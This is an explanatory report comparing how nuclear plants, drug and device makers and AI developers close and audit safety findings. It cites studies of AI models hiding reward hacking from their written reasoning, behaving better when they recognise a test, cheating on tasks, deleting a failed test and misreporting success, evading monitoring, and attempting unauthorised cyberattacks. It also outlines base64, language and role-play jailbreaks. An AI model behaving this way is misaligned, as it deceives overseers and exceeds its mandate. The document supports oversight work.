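A retest can mislead if developers have trained the model on the same signal they use to check it. In October 2026, Google described an example involving reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training through a shortcut, such as changing the tests its code is supposed to pass. Models often discuss such shortcuts in the reasoning they write before an answer, so people can look for them there. Google analyzed an existing training run to estimate what happens when training also acts on that written reasoning.

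Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that words related to hacking became 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions that go with reward hacking became 26 percent more common. Anyone who looked only at the words would have thought that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46.

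In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. It was a small run and not part of any model Google released, so we can't tell from it how common the problem is.

A plant would have the same problem if it paid mechanics for low vibration readings and let them choose where to put the sensor. Developers can guard against this by keeping at least one measure out of training and by examining what the model did as well as what it wrote. For reward hacking, that means checking whether the code really works.

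### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a pump, an AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to identify the tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

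*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2025) found that a model can behave differently when it recognises a test. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from its user. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent, but the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered its reasoning to make it more aware of being tested, it took fewer covert actions, and when they made it less aware, it took more. The training may well have worked to some extent, but the measured drop probably overstates how much.

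This is a smaller problem for the base64 jailbreak, because the encoded request looks like an attack whether a red-teamer or a criminal sends it. It is much more serious for findings about deception or about agents that exceed their instructions, where the developer wants to know what the model does when nothing seems to be at stake. Testers can build retests for these findings from records of real work, with private details removed, and compare the model's behavior with and without clues that it is being tested. If the failures disappear only when the clues are present, the finding should stay open.

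## Who decides that a finding is closed, and who checks that decision?

The engineer who rewrites a pump's maintenance instruction is usually the first to call the job finished. She knows the work best, but she also has a motive to believe it is done. An independent closure review is a check by someone who neither caused nor fixed the problem. Nuclear plants and device makers don't have to do one for every record they close, and they mostly skip it for minor problems. Instead, they rely on several partial checks, including outside inspectors who read a small sample of the records.

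### Inside a nuclear plant

Up to four groups look at a closed record. The law requires only the last of them.

| Who | What they usually do | Law or custom |
|---|---|---|
| Action owner | Does the work or arranges it, and attaches the evidence | Custom |
| Owner's manager | Agrees that the work is complete and closes the record | Custom |
| Corrective action review board | Reads the evaluation and the closure of the most serious cases | Custom |
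| Quality assurance auditors | Read a sample of records, often long after closure | Required by Appendix B |

A corrective action review board is a group of senior managers from several departments. Its members didn't repair the pump, so they may ask questions that the engineer and her manager overlooked. But they aren't independent of the schedule, because they are also responsible for the plant's budget and output, and leaving the pump on the open list can delay a restart.

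The auditors have a stronger position, because Criterion XVIII bars people from auditing their own area. NRC inspectors also check whether audits find real weaknesses and whether the plant then enters those weaknesses in its corrective action program. If auditors praised a department where inspectors keep finding faults, that counts against the plant.

Low-grade records often get no independent review. If a drawing has an error that affects nobody, the department that corrects the drawing commonly closes the record too, and no one outside the department sees it unless an auditor happens to pick it. This is reasonable for minor problems such as a cracked sidewalk, because spending half an hour on each of 10,000 closures would keep two or three people busy all year, mostly with trivia. The danger is that screeners will grade a serious problem too low. If they do this with a pump problem, it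 gets no root cause evaluation, and no independent reviewer sees the record who might notice that the evaluation is missing.

### Records closed to a work order

Plants often close a condition report as soon as someone opens a work order for the repair, so that staff don't have to track the same job in two systems. Suppose a plant closes a report about a corroding bolt on a pump's base this way and schedules the repair for the spring refueling shutdown. In spring, the planners run short of time and move the job to the next shutdown, 18 months later. A year after they postpone it, someone cancels the work order because it looks like a duplicate. The corrective action program still lists the problem as closed, although no one has repaired the bolt.

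The NRC lets plants schedule corrective actions through their ordinary work system if they evaluate any decision to defer or cancel one. Repeatedly deferring work orders or design changes without evaluating the risk counts against a plant. Inspectors apply a stricter standard to actions meant to stop a significant problem from recurring. The plant must track those to completion in the corrective action program itself, so it can't close the record by transferring the action to a work order.

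The weak point is that the planner may not know a closed report depends on the job he is canceling. A flag on the work order would fix this if canceling the job automatically reopened the report.

AI developers could lose findings in the same way. A safety team might close the base64 jailbreak because the training team has agreed to add encoded requests to the next model's training data. Two months later, the training team drops those examples because they made the model worse at programming. The training team has no reason to look up a closed finding, so nobody tells the safety team that the plan has changed.

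### The quality unit at a drug maker

Under 21 CFR 211.22, a drug company must have a quality control unit, so it can't leave its production department to decide that a finding is closed. The unit has the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging and finished drugs, and to review production records to make sure that someone has fully investigated any errors. The company must put the unit's responsibilities and procedures in writing and follow them.

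If a production manager reports that a faulty mixer is fixed but the quality unit thinks the investigation stopped too early, the unit can refuse to release the batch, and the company can't lawfully sell it. The quality unit can therefore object while the company still needs its approval, whereas a nuclear auditor typically reads the record after the finding is closed.

The regulation doesn't mention CAPA, but by custom the quality unit also approves the closure of CAPA records. This gives most drug makers something close to an independent closure review, although the unit's staff work for the company and know what a rejected batch costs. Device makers have no equivalent rule on closure.

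### What NRC inspectors check

The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant, and they see some corrective action records in their routine work. Inspectors also choose a few problems each year to follow up in depth, and a visiting team periodically judges the whole program. In 2026 the agency cut the team's work sharply and increased the number of follow-ups. The table compares the NRC procedure that took effect in January 2024 with its September 2026 version.

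| | January 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Team inspection | Every 2 years | Every 3 years |
| Hours per team inspection | 250, plus or minus 38 | 64 to 81 |
| Usual team | 4 inspectors | 2 inspectors |
| What the team reviews | Corrective action program, lessons from other plants, the plant's audits, and staff's freedom to raise concerns | Corrective action program |
| Minimum follow-ups per year | 4 | 7 |
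| Hours for follow-ups per year | 74, plus or minus 10, at a plant with two reactors | 90 to 110 |

The team's time falls from 125 hours a year to an average of about 24 over the cycle. Time for follow-ups rises by about 26 hours, roughly a quarter of the team's reduction.

The rise from four follow-ups to seven also looks larger than it is, because inspectors may now use follow-ups for work other than reviewing corrective actions. They may review the plant's audits, its use of lessons from other plants or its staff's willingness to raise concerns, which the team used to cover. They may also check the performance data that the company sends to the NRC.

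Even seven is a small sample. If a plant closed 100 significant problems in a year and ten of those closures were unsound, an inspector who picked four at random would have a 35 percent chance of finding at least one unsound closure. With seven, the chance would be 53 percent. Inspectors choose by risk, not at random, so they should do better, but a plant could still close several serious problems badly without the NRC noticing that year.

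The NRC requires some checks regardless of what inspectors choose to sample. Inspectors must review in depth any "white" finding that the company identified itself. They must also return to any corrective actions for a more serious finding that the plant had not finished when a special inspection ended.

Under the NRC's *Guidance for Problem Identification and Resolution Inspection Reports* (2026), the team must also list in its report the documents it read, the standards it applied, and the past violations whose corrections it checked. If it concludes that the program is weak, it must give examples. Readers can therefore see which closures the team examined and which known violations it did not review.

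### Why the NRC cut the team inspection

The NRC's staff wanted to end the regular team inspection. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 had required the agency to make its oversight more efficient, and an executive order in May 2025 directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens. The staff responded in February 2026 with *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, a plan to cut routine inspection hours at reactors by 38 percent.

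The plan rested mainly on the industry's improved record. Possible precursors to a serious accident had fallen by about 60 percent since 2000, and reactor scrams (sudden shutdowns) had fallen by about half. For the team inspection, the staff looked at ten years of results. Inspectors had made 972 findings under the procedure on corrective action programs, more than under any other. Only 12 were white, and the visiting teams had made none of those. The staff concluded that resident and regional inspectors were more likely to find serious faults in their ordinary work. The NRC would still have sent a team if a plant's program gave cause for concern.

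The staff acknowledged that without large teams, the agency might miss hidden faults and be slower to notice early signs of declining safety.

The five commissioners who run the NRC didn't accept the proposal to end the inspection. They chose one of six other options the staff had considered, which are listed in the NRC's *Other Options Considered for the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program Revision*. In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), a memorandum of 25 March, they kept the team inspection but scheduled it every three years, cut the team from four inspectors to two, and limited the inspection to the corrective action program.

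The memorandum didn't set the number of hours. NRC staff first planned on 105 to 121 hours, according to Obadina and Siwy's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*. In September the agency reduced this to 64 to 81 hours, and the only explanation in the NRC procedure's revision history is that the inspection now takes one week.

#### Crowell's objections

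The sharpest public criticism came from Commissioner Crowell, who called the staff's case for ending the team inspection "problematic" in *Commissioner Crowell’s Comments on SECY-26-0014*. He accepted that the teams had made no white findings in ten years but thought that was the wrong way to judge them. The teams exist to assess whether a plant's own program can find and fix problems. If the teams do that well, the plant corrects a weakness before it becomes serious enough to produce a white finding.

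Crowell also wanted some reviewers to come from outside the plant. Resident inspectors know the equipment and the people, which helps them notice when something is wrong, but they see the same program every day and may get used to the way it runs. He argued that inspectors not assigned to the site can judge it more objectively and help keep standards consistent between plants.

Crowell's other concern was that the same package raised the NRC's threshold for documenting findings. A fault now generally must have had some actual effect to be documented. One that only reduces a safety system's margin, while the system can still do its job, counts as minor. The company must still correct it, but Crowell pointed out that some faults that used to appear in public inspection reports will now appear only in the plant's own corrective action program. Outsiders will therefore depend more on the plant's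 closure decisions, while the team that checks those decisions gets smaller.

Crowell also thought the staff had made the existing program look steadier than it was. The staff compared about 2,165 inspection hours per site in 2000 with 2,012 in the current program, but he noted that the figure had peaked near 2,400 between 2007 and 2012. He recalled that investigators of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident found the NRC had been too preoccupied with licensing new plants to watch the existing ones properly. The commissioners' own memorandum describes the agency's resource focus as shifting "from oversight to licensing".

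He conceded that the old inspection had suffered from "excessive scope creep", because the agency kept adding to the procedure after each major event. The NRC revision history supports this, showing additions after problems at the Davis-Besse plant in 2003 and at Browns Ferry and Fort Calhoun in 2023. He voted for the smaller triennial inspection that two other commissioners, Wright and Weaver, had proposed. In *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Wright was warmer about the staff's work, crediting it with "a strong analytical foundation".

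The narrower scope is fairly easy to defend, since it keeps the team on the one program that every other safety check depends on. The cut in hours is harder to defend, because two people have one week to judge three years of records, perhaps 30,000 of them. The industry's better record doesn't show how plants will perform under lighter inspections, because they achieved it under the older, heavier ones.

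The NRC plans to review the effects of the changes by December 2028. Most plants will have had no more than one of the new team inspections by then. The NRC memorandum allows the staff to adjust the program again if safety declines significantly.

### What FDA investigators check at device makers

FDA investigators no longer have to look at CAPA in every routine inspection. The FDA program that took effect in February 2026 requires them to do so in only two of seven types of inspection.

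| Type of inspection | When the FDA uses it | Must it cover corrective and preventive action? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline surveillance | The site has no inspection history, or risk factors call for a full look | Yes |
| Preapproval | A company has applied to sell a new high-risk device | Yes |
| Non-baseline surveillance | The last inspection led to no regulatory action | No |
| Compliance follow-up | The last inspection led to regulatory action | Only for the faults behind that action |
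| For-cause | A complaint or other signal suggests a problem | No |
| Specific product risk | The FDA is concerned about a type of product or operation | No |
| Postmarket | About 8 to 12 months after approval of a high-risk device | No |

In the five types without a general requirement, the investigator must choose at least one topic from each of six areas of the company's quality system. Corrective action, preventive action and internal audits are in the same area as complaint handling and several other topics. An investigator on a routine visit to the insulin pump company could choose complaint handling, confirm that the staff recorded every report of a cracked cover, and never open the CAPA file on how they fixed the molding machine. But under the program, investigators should consider more topics if they find something wrong, and the instructions for a particular inspection may add some.

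An important exception is that if FDA investigators made written observations at the previous inspection, the next one should review whether the company corrected them adequately. The investigator considers whether the company looked for the cause, how widely it applied the correction, whether it verified that the action worked, and how long all this took. But the FDA may never look at a fault that the company found, fixed and closed by itself, and most test findings at an AI developer would be of that kind.

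Investigators can also now read internal audit reports, which the FDA did not previously review. They must cover internal audits in baseline and preapproval inspections and may cover them in others. If an internal auditor wrote in March that nobody had calibrated the molding machine, and the company closed the issue in April, the investigator can compare the two records and ask what happened in between.

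The FDA doesn't carry out routine surveillance inspections at device makers' sites enrolled in the Medical Device Single Audit Program. Private organizations audit these sites instead, and regulators in several countries accept the audits. Regulators must recognize an auditing organization before it can take part. If an audit reveals a threat to public health, the organization must tell the regulators within five working days of finishing the audit. The FDA can still inspect an enrolled site for cause or to follow up earlier violations.

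### Who confirms a fix at an AI developer

The leading AI developers have published rules about who decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and advises the company's leadership, which makes the final decision. A board committee oversees the process. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework leaves the decision to a corporate governance body. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave it to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer". The policy also provided for an outside review, about once a year, of whether the company had followed its procedures. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

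These rules concern whole models. None of the three documents named a person who must confirm that a particular jailbreak no longer works, and none barred the team that wrote a fix from closing the finding. A developer could have a good unpublished internal rule on this, but an outsider who reports a jailbreak has no way of knowing whether it does, as Barton-Cooper found with SpaceXAI.

Outside bodies test AI models, and a few come close to checking fixes. In September 2025 Anthropic described its work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, whose staff had attacked several versions of its safeguards. The testers found a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges by encoding them, much like the base64 trick. Anthropic responded by restructuring the safeguards instead of blocking that one attack. Access to successive versions meant the testers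 could see whether earlier weaknesses came back.

The institutes were testing safeguards, though, not reviewing the company's list of closed findings. If a contractor had reported a different jailbreak and an engineer had closed the report too early, the institutes would have noticed only if they happened to try the same attack. The outside evaluations in the EU's code of practice have the same limit, since they assess the risks of a model as a whole. No outside body has publicly described checking a sample of a developer's closed findings, the way the NRC samples a plant's records.

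### Possible reviewers for AI findings

A developer that wanted independent closure reviews could turn to a separate internal team, an outside auditor or a government institute.

| Reviewer | Independence | Skill | Access to records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate internal team | Didn't write the fix, but has the same employer and launch date | High, with detailed knowledge of the company's systems | Potentially complete |
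| Outside auditor or testing firm | Works for someone else, but the developer usually pays | Varies, since few firms are good at both reading records and attacking models | Whatever the contract allows |
| Government institute | Doesn't need the developer's money, but may need its cooperation | High in areas such as weapons and cyberattacks, with limited staff | Usually by voluntary agreement |

The internal team is the only one of these that could review every serious closure. It can start the same day and see the original transcripts, the filter code and the retest results. But if it reports to the executive responsible for the launch, it will find it hard to keep a finding open in launch week. Drug makers deal with the same weakness through the quality unit, which can hold a batch. The internal team should likewise report to someone else and be able to hold up a release until it is satisfied.

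An outside auditor is better suited to taking samples. If a developer closes 40 serious findings in a year and four of those closures are unsound, an auditor who rechecks ten at random has about a 70 percent chance of catching at least one. The auditor must choose the ten, because a company that picks its own sample will pick its best work. The sample should also include some low-grade findings, because perhaps nobody else has looked at them and a few will have the wrong grade. For each sampled finding, the auditor should rerun the attack as well as read the file. Repeating a test is much easier on a model than on a pump, provided that the developer has kept the original prompts and settings.

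A testing firm paid by the developer may lose the contract if it reopens too many findings. Medical device regulators reduce this risk by deciding which auditing organizations may take part, so a company can't simply hire the most lenient one. Nobody has comparable power over firms that test AI models, but a developer could make it harder for itself to punish a strict auditor by signing a multi-year contract and promising to publish the results.

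A government institute would be most useful for the few findings that other reviewers can't judge properly. For example, a reviewer may need classified information to tell whether a model's answer would help someone build a chemical weapon. An institute can also compare developers, and may notice that two of them closed the same jailbreak on very different evidence. But an institute that relies on voluntary agreements sees only what the developer chooses to show, whereas NRC inspectors have a legal right to a plant's records.

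Even that right doesn't guarantee that anyone will have time to read them. The NRC reduced its team inspection from 250 hours to 81 or fewer within a year, partly because of instructions from Congress and the president that had nothing to do with any particular plant. If a government institute were an AI developer's only independent check, a similar cut could leave the developer with none.

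## How are repeat problems detected?

A plant can close every record properly and still miss a problem, because whoever reviews a closure usually reads one record at a time. The two fans and the valve motor that ran hot after servicing could each have a sound repair and a complete file. Someone has to compare the three files to notice that mechanics used the same grease on all three machines.

### Codes, counts and thresholds

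Nobody can find such patterns by reading 10,000 free-text reports a year. A word search doesn't solve this, since one mechanic writes "ran hot" where another writes "bearing temp high". Plants therefore give each record codes from fixed lists, typically for the equipment, the type of failure and the cause. The records from the earlier example might look like this:

| Record | Equipment | Type of failure | Cause |
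|---|---|---|---|
| First fan | Fan | Overheating | Not investigated |
| Second fan | Fan | Overheating | Not investigated |
| Valve motor | Motor | Overheating | Not investigated |
| Emergency pump | Pump | Vibration | Wrong grease in instruction |

Counting by equipment finds two fans, and counting by type of failure adds the valve motor, but neither count includes the emergency pump. A cause code would link all four machines, but only the pump has one, because plants don't investigate minor faults in depth. A code for recent work, such as "lubricated this month", would have linked them without any investigation. Analysts can only count what the codes describe, so they also need to read some of the records.

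Next, the analyst counts the records under each code and compares the count with a threshold. Suppose the plant normally gets four reports of overheating a quarter. Some quarters will bring six or seven by luck. If reports arrive independently at a steady average rate λ, the Poisson model gives the chance of exactly k reports in a quarter:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!

With λ = 4, the chance of eight or fewer reports is 97.9 percent, so nine or more would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time. The plant might set its threshold at nine.

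A plant that tracks 50 codes like this one should still expect about one false alarm a quarter. It will also miss some real changes. If the true rate doubles to eight a quarter, the chance of nine or more reports in a given quarter is only about 41 percent. Rare faults need a much lower threshold. If a fault normally occurs once every 15 months, two in the same quarter are about as unlikely as nine reports of overheating at the normal rate.

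When a count reaches the threshold, the analyst files a new condition report about the trend. Screeners grade it like any other report and may grade it higher than the individual faults. The report's owner looks for a common cause, while the original nine records can stay closed if the repairs were sound. The trend also gets its own effectiveness review, which might require the count to stay near four for the next year. Without this separate report, nobody would be responsible for the pattern, because each of the nine people would have fixed only one machine. If the owner finds nine unrelated causes, she can write that down and close the report.

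### Trends that a plant has stopped noticing

Twice a year, NRC inspectors look for trends that might point to a more serious safety problem. The NRC budgets 20 to 24 hours per site for the two reviews combined. Inspectors must consider whether findings have similar causes and whether those causes are themselves a concern, rather than simply adding the findings together. For example, several failures to follow procedures in radiation protection may point to a problem in that department. If maintenance and security staff also fail to follow procedures, the weakness may affect the whole plant. Inspectors count it against the plant if they find several trends that its own analysts missed.

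The inspectors also look for repeat problems outside the corrective action program, in the departmental lists and operator workarounds mentioned earlier and in audit reports, equipment health reports and backlogs. A fan might have one condition report but five entries on a list of repeated repairs, so counting only condition reports would miss the repetition.

Inspectors may also reread closed records for signs that staff have come to accept a fault as normal. The signs listed by the NRC include loosened acceptance criteria, decisions to use a faulty part "as is", shrinking safety margins and repeated work orders. A statistical threshold can contribute to this problem. If overheating reports gradually rise from four a quarter to six and the analyst updates the baseline, the threshold for a 2 percent false-alarm rate rises from nine to twelve, so it takes more failures to trigger an investigation.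 The plant could avoid this by keeping the original baseline until someone explains the increase.

Reviewing a longer period also helps detect repeat problems. For the five-year reviews mentioned earlier, the NRC's triennial inspection team searches the plant's records for problems that worsen with age, such as deteriorating cooling-water systems, boric acid deposits and aging electronics. Suppose a cooling-water valve clogged once in each of the first two years, then two, three and four times. An inspector who saw only the last two years might attribute the difference between three and four to chance, but the five-year record shows a steady rise. The NRC strengthened its reviews of long-standing problems in 2003, after the missed trend at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

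### The data-analysis duty on device makers

Clause 8.4 of ISO 13485 requires device makers to have documented procedures for collecting and analyzing data that show whether their quality system is suitable, adequate and effective. The analysis must cover at least customer feedback, suppliers, audits, whether products meet their requirements, and trends in products and processes, along with service reports where appropriate. Each company chooses its own methods, including any statistical techniques and how far to use them. It must keep records of the results and, if they show that the quality system isn't working, use them to make improvements.

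The clause doesn't set a threshold or a list of codes. Because the clause covers suppliers as well as complaints and rejected parts, the insulin pump company might find that the cracks began when it started buying a cheaper plastic.

The FDA's 1999 inspection guide, written for the old device rule, shows how investigators tested this kind of analysis. They checked whether companies compared trends across sources, for instance by looking for the same fault in service records and complaints. One suggested technique was Pareto analysis, which ranks problems by how often they occur to show which few account for most of the trouble. Investigators also checked that each type of failure described in individual investigation files appeared in the company's summary charts, because a type missing from the charts couldn't have contributed to any trend.

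The guide also told investigators to ask whether companies analyzed products that passed. If the covers must withstand 45 newtons and their average strength falls from 60 to 52 over a year, the factory may not have rejected any, but the molding machine or the plastic has probably changed. AI developers could use this idea with little change. A model that complies with 0.2 percent of harmful requests in March, 0.4 percent in June and 0.7 percent in September has passed a 1 percent limit every time. Even with no test finding to log, the developer would have a good reason to open a record for the trend.

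### What counts as the same AI finding

Analysts at a plant can usually tell whether the same pump has failed again. When an AI developer gets two similar findings, the wording of the prompt, the model and the safeguards may all have changed in between. Whether the second finding is a repeat depends on which code the analyst uses. Suppose a developer logs these four findings in one year:

| Month | Prompt | Attack method | Safeguard that should have caught it | Possible harm |
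|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Request about a water company's control system, in base64 | Encoding | Input filter | Attack on a water supply |
| May | Request for a fake bank email, in base64 | Encoding | Input filter | Fraud |
| July | Request about a water company's control system, in Zulu | Uncommon language | Input filter | Attack on a water supply |
| September | Long role-play with a water engineer | Role-play | Refusal training | Attack on a water supply |

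These four findings are unrelated if the analyst codes them by prompt. If she codes them by method, the May finding is a repeat of the March one. Coding by safeguard groups March, May and July, and coding by harm groups March, July and September.

Coding findings by prompt is easiest, and testers need the prompt to rerun the attack. But prompt codes are nearly useless for spotting trends, since changing one comma creates a new code. Coding by attack method is better because each method covers many wordings. Attackers combine methods and invent new ones, so some findings will need two codes and the list of methods will need regular updates.

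The failed safeguard is probably the most useful code for getting a problem fixed, because it usually identifies a team that can fix it. But a successful jailbreak gets past every safeguard in its way, so investigators have to judge which one should have stopped it. That requires internal logs, which outside researchers can't see.

Codes that classify problems by harm stay the same for years and managers understand them, but they also group unrelated weaknesses together. Ezell and colleagues give the example of two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, with similar harms. One involved unexpected braking and the other a misread stop sign, but a system with too little detail would record both as collisions with the same technical cause.

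Ezell and colleagues propose coding causes instead. Their scheme has three groups: system factors, such as training data; contextual factors, such as a web page with hidden instructions; and what they call cognitive errors, in which an agent overlooks something, misunderstands it, decides badly or acts incorrectly. They class the base64 trick as a failure of understanding and relate it to cases where a model succeeds at a task in English but fails in another language. This classification could link the Zulu finding to the two base64 findings. Developers often only suspect a cause, so the analyst should mark such codes as provisional and avoid relying on them alone.

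A developer could record all of these codes and still define a repeat in one way, as the same kind of attack getting past a safeguard with the same job, whatever the wording, subject or model version. On this definition, the May finding repeats the March finding. The July finding doesn't, but it would still add to the count for the input filter. The definition refers to the safeguard's job because a developer may replace its filter with another company's product, and that shouldn't reset the count.

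The date of the fix matters too. If the developer was still working on the March finding in May, the second finding is more evidence of an open problem and belongs in the same record. If the developer had closed the March finding in April, the corrective action failed or was too narrow, and somebody needs to reopen the finding. A count that combines both cases can't show whether fixes are working.

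Findings that don't involve an attacker need a code for the model's behavior. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports simulated cybersecurity tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on OpenAI's models. AISI looked for attacks that nobody had authorized, including supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized attacks at a higher rate than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A developer that filed these findings by behavior would see one problem that got worse, rather than three separate entries filed by model version. AISI ran GPT-6 Astra with its cyber classifiers off, so the result concerns what the model attempted, and the rate for the product with its safeguards on could be much lower.

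### Changes in testers, tools and models

The number of findings depends on how hard people look for them. Suppose testers log 12 findings in 400 hours in the first quarter and 18 in 900 hours in the second. The count rises by half, but the rate falls by a third:

- First quarter: 12 ÷ 400 = 3 findings per 100 hours
- Second quarter: 18 ÷ 900 = 2 findings per 100 hours

The count alone would make the model look worse, but the lower rate doesn't prove that it improved. If the true rate had stayed the same, a split of the 30 findings at least this favorable to the second quarter would occur about 18 percent of the time.

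The average rate can also fall while the rate for one kind of test rises. Perhaps testers spent 400 hours on cyberattacks in each quarter and the extra 500 hours in the second quarter on a new voice feature. If the cyberattack work produced 16 of the second quarter's 18 findings, its rate rose from 3 to 4 findings per 100 hours, while the voice feature's 2 findings in 500 hours pulled the average down. The developer should therefore calculate a separate rate for each kind of test.

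Hours are a rough measure of effort because testers differ so much in skill. In November 2026, the security company Gray Swan held a public contest to break AI models. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people took part, and only 1,179 of them broke a model even once. If a developer hired a few of those 1,179, its rate of findings could jump without any change to its models.

New tools can have the same effect. Switching between two of the automated judges in the study of Claude models discussed earlier would look like an enormous trend. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations someone built. If the evaluations change along with the model, the comparison loses most of its meaning. When a developer adopts a new judge or attack tool,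 it should run both the old and new versions on the same model for at least one round. If the old tool finds 20 failures and the new one finds 30, the developer knows roughly how much of the next increase to attribute to the change of tool.

Scores on a fixed test can improve because the model has learned the test. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. A developer can check for this by running a fresh set of test items alongside the fixed one. If failures become less common on the fixed set but not on the fresh one, the improvement is probably narrow.

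More capable models may also do more work in each session. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding its instructions with each action. If a typical session grows from 50 actions to 200, the share of sessions with a failure rises from about 0.5 to 2 percent, even though the failure rate per action hasn't changed. Both rates are worth tracking, because users still see four times as many sessions with a failure.

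Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep a change log for each model version, covering its training and the surrounding code. An analyst could mark these changes on the trend chart, along with any changes of judge, test set or red team. She also needs the old data, but in 2025 Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a policy violation. There are good privacy reasons for such limits, but they rule out a five-year review of user conversations. The developer would have to keep the coded findings, with private details removed, after deleting the conversations.

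### What public data can support

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents* of cases in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The list had 44 entries in June 2026. METR codes each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs.

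These codes would work for almost any agent, but the number of entries can't show a trend. METR took 18 cases from its own tests, where its staff found more than 100 cheating solutions and kept the ones that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Companies shared two cases anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. Thirteen of those 21 involved Claude Mythos Preview and only one involved Claude Opus 4.6, but that could be because Anthropic described more incidents in one report than in the other. A developer that published nothing would have no entries from this source. METR also says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

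*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, is a much larger collection, with 3,607 reports from users of AI agents. The reports come from public posts, and an AI model assigned the codes. One report can have several codes, so the category counts add up to about 4,900. The second-largest category, with 43 percent of reports, is "other misalignment". When a catch-all code gets that big, the list of codes needs work, because new patterns may go unnoticed in it. The reports are unverified, and their number depends on how many people use agents and choose to complain in public.

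Rates from real use are more informative. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 sessions in which AI agents wrote software, drawn from a public dataset and the research organization Transluce's own work. An agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2 percent of sessions, and about 2 percent contained a serious case of evading monitoring. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. Repeating the study each quarter with the same classification codes and similar users could show a trend. A single round gives only a starting point, and Transluce's staff may use agents differently from most programmers.

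Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, is better suited to comparing successive models, because the company runs its own tests on new releases. It keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and covers 78 models. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this benchmark uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1 percent.

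However, the uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so a score of 7 percent for the next version could be due to chance. Coverage is also uneven. The tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse include 54 models, but the cheating test includes only 20, so many older models have no score to compare with. Faisal adds that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, and that it has a written conflict-of-interest policy.

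The contest results require more careful interpretation than the benchmarks. Gray Swan counted 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts in the November contest, a rate of 2.8 percent. Break rates for individual models ranged from 0.3 to 11.4 percent, so the overall rate depends heavily on which models took part. If the next contest left out the weakest models, the overall rate would fall even if no developer had fixed anything.

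## How have these systems failed, and is there evidence that they work?

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and Philips Respironics, which makes breathing machines, both had formal systems for correcting problems, and both systems failed. Staff at Davis-Besse reported rust-colored deposits on top of the reactor in 1996, 1998 and 2000, but each time they restarted it without checking properly for corrosion. In March 2002, workers found a hole in the steel. Philips Respironics opened a file on crumbling foam in April 2018 and closed it ten weeks later, three years before it recalled more than 15 million devices. There is plenty of evidence about how these two systems failed, but much less about how often such systems succeed.

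### Boric acid at Davis-Besse

The water that cools Davis-Besse's reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. When this water leaks, it flashes to steam and leaves the acid behind as crystals. Dry crystals do little harm to steel, but in tests of leaking nozzles, a wet solution corroded it by about 4 inches a year. The lid of the reactor vessel, called the head, is 6.63 inches of carbon steel with a thin stainless steel liner. Dozens of nozzles for the control rods pass through it, and the industry had known since 1991 that such nozzles could crack.

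The gaskets in the bolted joints above the head had often leaked, so staff who found acid on the head already had a harmless explanation for it. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* describes how they handled the main warnings.

| Year | What staff reported | What they did | What they left undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Rust-colored deposits near one nozzle; only 50 to 60 percent of the head visible | Kept the report open for nearly three years, then closed it partly on the assumption that dry acid wouldn't corrode the head | Didn't explain the color or see the center of the head |
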